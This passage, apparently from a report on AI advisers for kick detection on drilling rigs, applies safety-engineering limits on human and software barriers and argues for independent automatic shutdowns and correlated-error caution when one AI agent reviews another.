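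For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers at Microsoft who worked with tools that combine several agents. The developers thought of these tools as teams, with agents in roles such as assistant and reviewer. They described errors that spread from one agent to the next and agents that got stuck in unproductive loops, and they wanted to be able to trace an error back to its source. Because these developers built such systems, a driller would presumably find them at least as hard to follow, although the tools have changed a great deal since the interviews.

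Thinking of agents as a team could also lead people to trust the reviewing agent too much. Human reviewers are useful because they tend to make different mistakes from the people they check. In the word-puzzle study, different models matched one another on which puzzles were hard more closely than any of them matched people. The two comparisons used somewhat different measures, but they suggest that a reviewing agent may miss what the first agent missed. The user needs a record of the steps and a required stop before the agent does anything irreversible. Giving the agent no access to equipment that could cause an accident is safer still.

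### The tenfold limit on human barriers

Safety engineers have a rule for how much protection a company may assume it gets from a person. They describe a barrier by its risk reduction factor:

risk reduction factor = dangerous events without the barrier / dangerous events with it

Markussen and colleagues report that safety standards recommend assuming a factor of at most 10 for a barrier that a person must activate. A factor of 10 means that the barrier fails once in every ten times it is needed.

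They also set a limit on ordinary control software. Unless developers have built the software to a recognised safety standard, which is very demanding for AI, a company has to assume that the software will develop a dangerous hidden fault more than once in ten years. Together, the limits restrict what a company can claim for a rig where an AI system controls a hazardous process. The shutdown in the last row is an invented example, and the calculation requires each barrier to be independent of the others.

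| Protection | Best claim the company can make |
|---|---|
| AI control system alone | One dangerous event in 10 years |
| With an operator who has to notice and respond | One in 100 years |
| With an automatic shutdown as well, which works 99 times in 100 | One in 10,000 years |

If each rig has one event in 100 years, which may sound reassuring for a single rig, a company with 50 such rigs should expect one every two years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the event would be, and in the Norwegian petroleum industry the operating companies usually set the criteria for acceptable risk.

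The limit applies slightly differently to the kick adviser, because the danger comes from the well. Suppose a rig has two kicks a year, and safety depends on the driller reading the adviser's output and shutting in the well. The company should assume that this fails at least once in ten kicks, or once every five years. If the supplier improves the adviser to detect 99 per cent of kicks instead of 90, the company should still assume the same failure rate, because a person still has to believe the warning and act on it.

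Ten is also the maximum, and some operators will not reach it. The driller has to be able to detect the problem without the AI system, and early enough to act. A driller whose only sign of a kick is the adviser's warning will miss the kick if the adviser fails to give one. Markussen and colleagues want companies to work out in advance which unsafe conditions could arise without an alarm, how a person would notice each one, and whether there would be time to respond.

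A driller with a good general-level understanding might well succeed more than nine times in ten in a simulator. That would be a good reason to keep the training, but the company shouldn't claim a factor of 100 from that result, because the simulator can't reproduce every long, quiet night shift or a failure that nobody thought to include.

Further protection has to come from barriers that act without the driller. An automatic barrier would work better with its own sensors and a simple threshold, set high enough that only an unmistakable influx triggers it, than under the AI adviser's control. At the rates assumed earlier, the adviser gives 495 false warnings in 10,000 drilling periods, so if it could shut in the well by itself, the rig would lose 495 days at a day for each unnecessary shut-in. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) cites an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that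 covers this arrangement, in which safety functions without AI protect equipment that AI controls. The adviser could then keep giving early, often mistaken warnings for the driller to check.

Some restrictions reduce the harm from a wrong output even when the driller believes it. For example, a company can keep people out of the area while a machine is moving, or forbid mud transfers while the crew is drilling a risky section.
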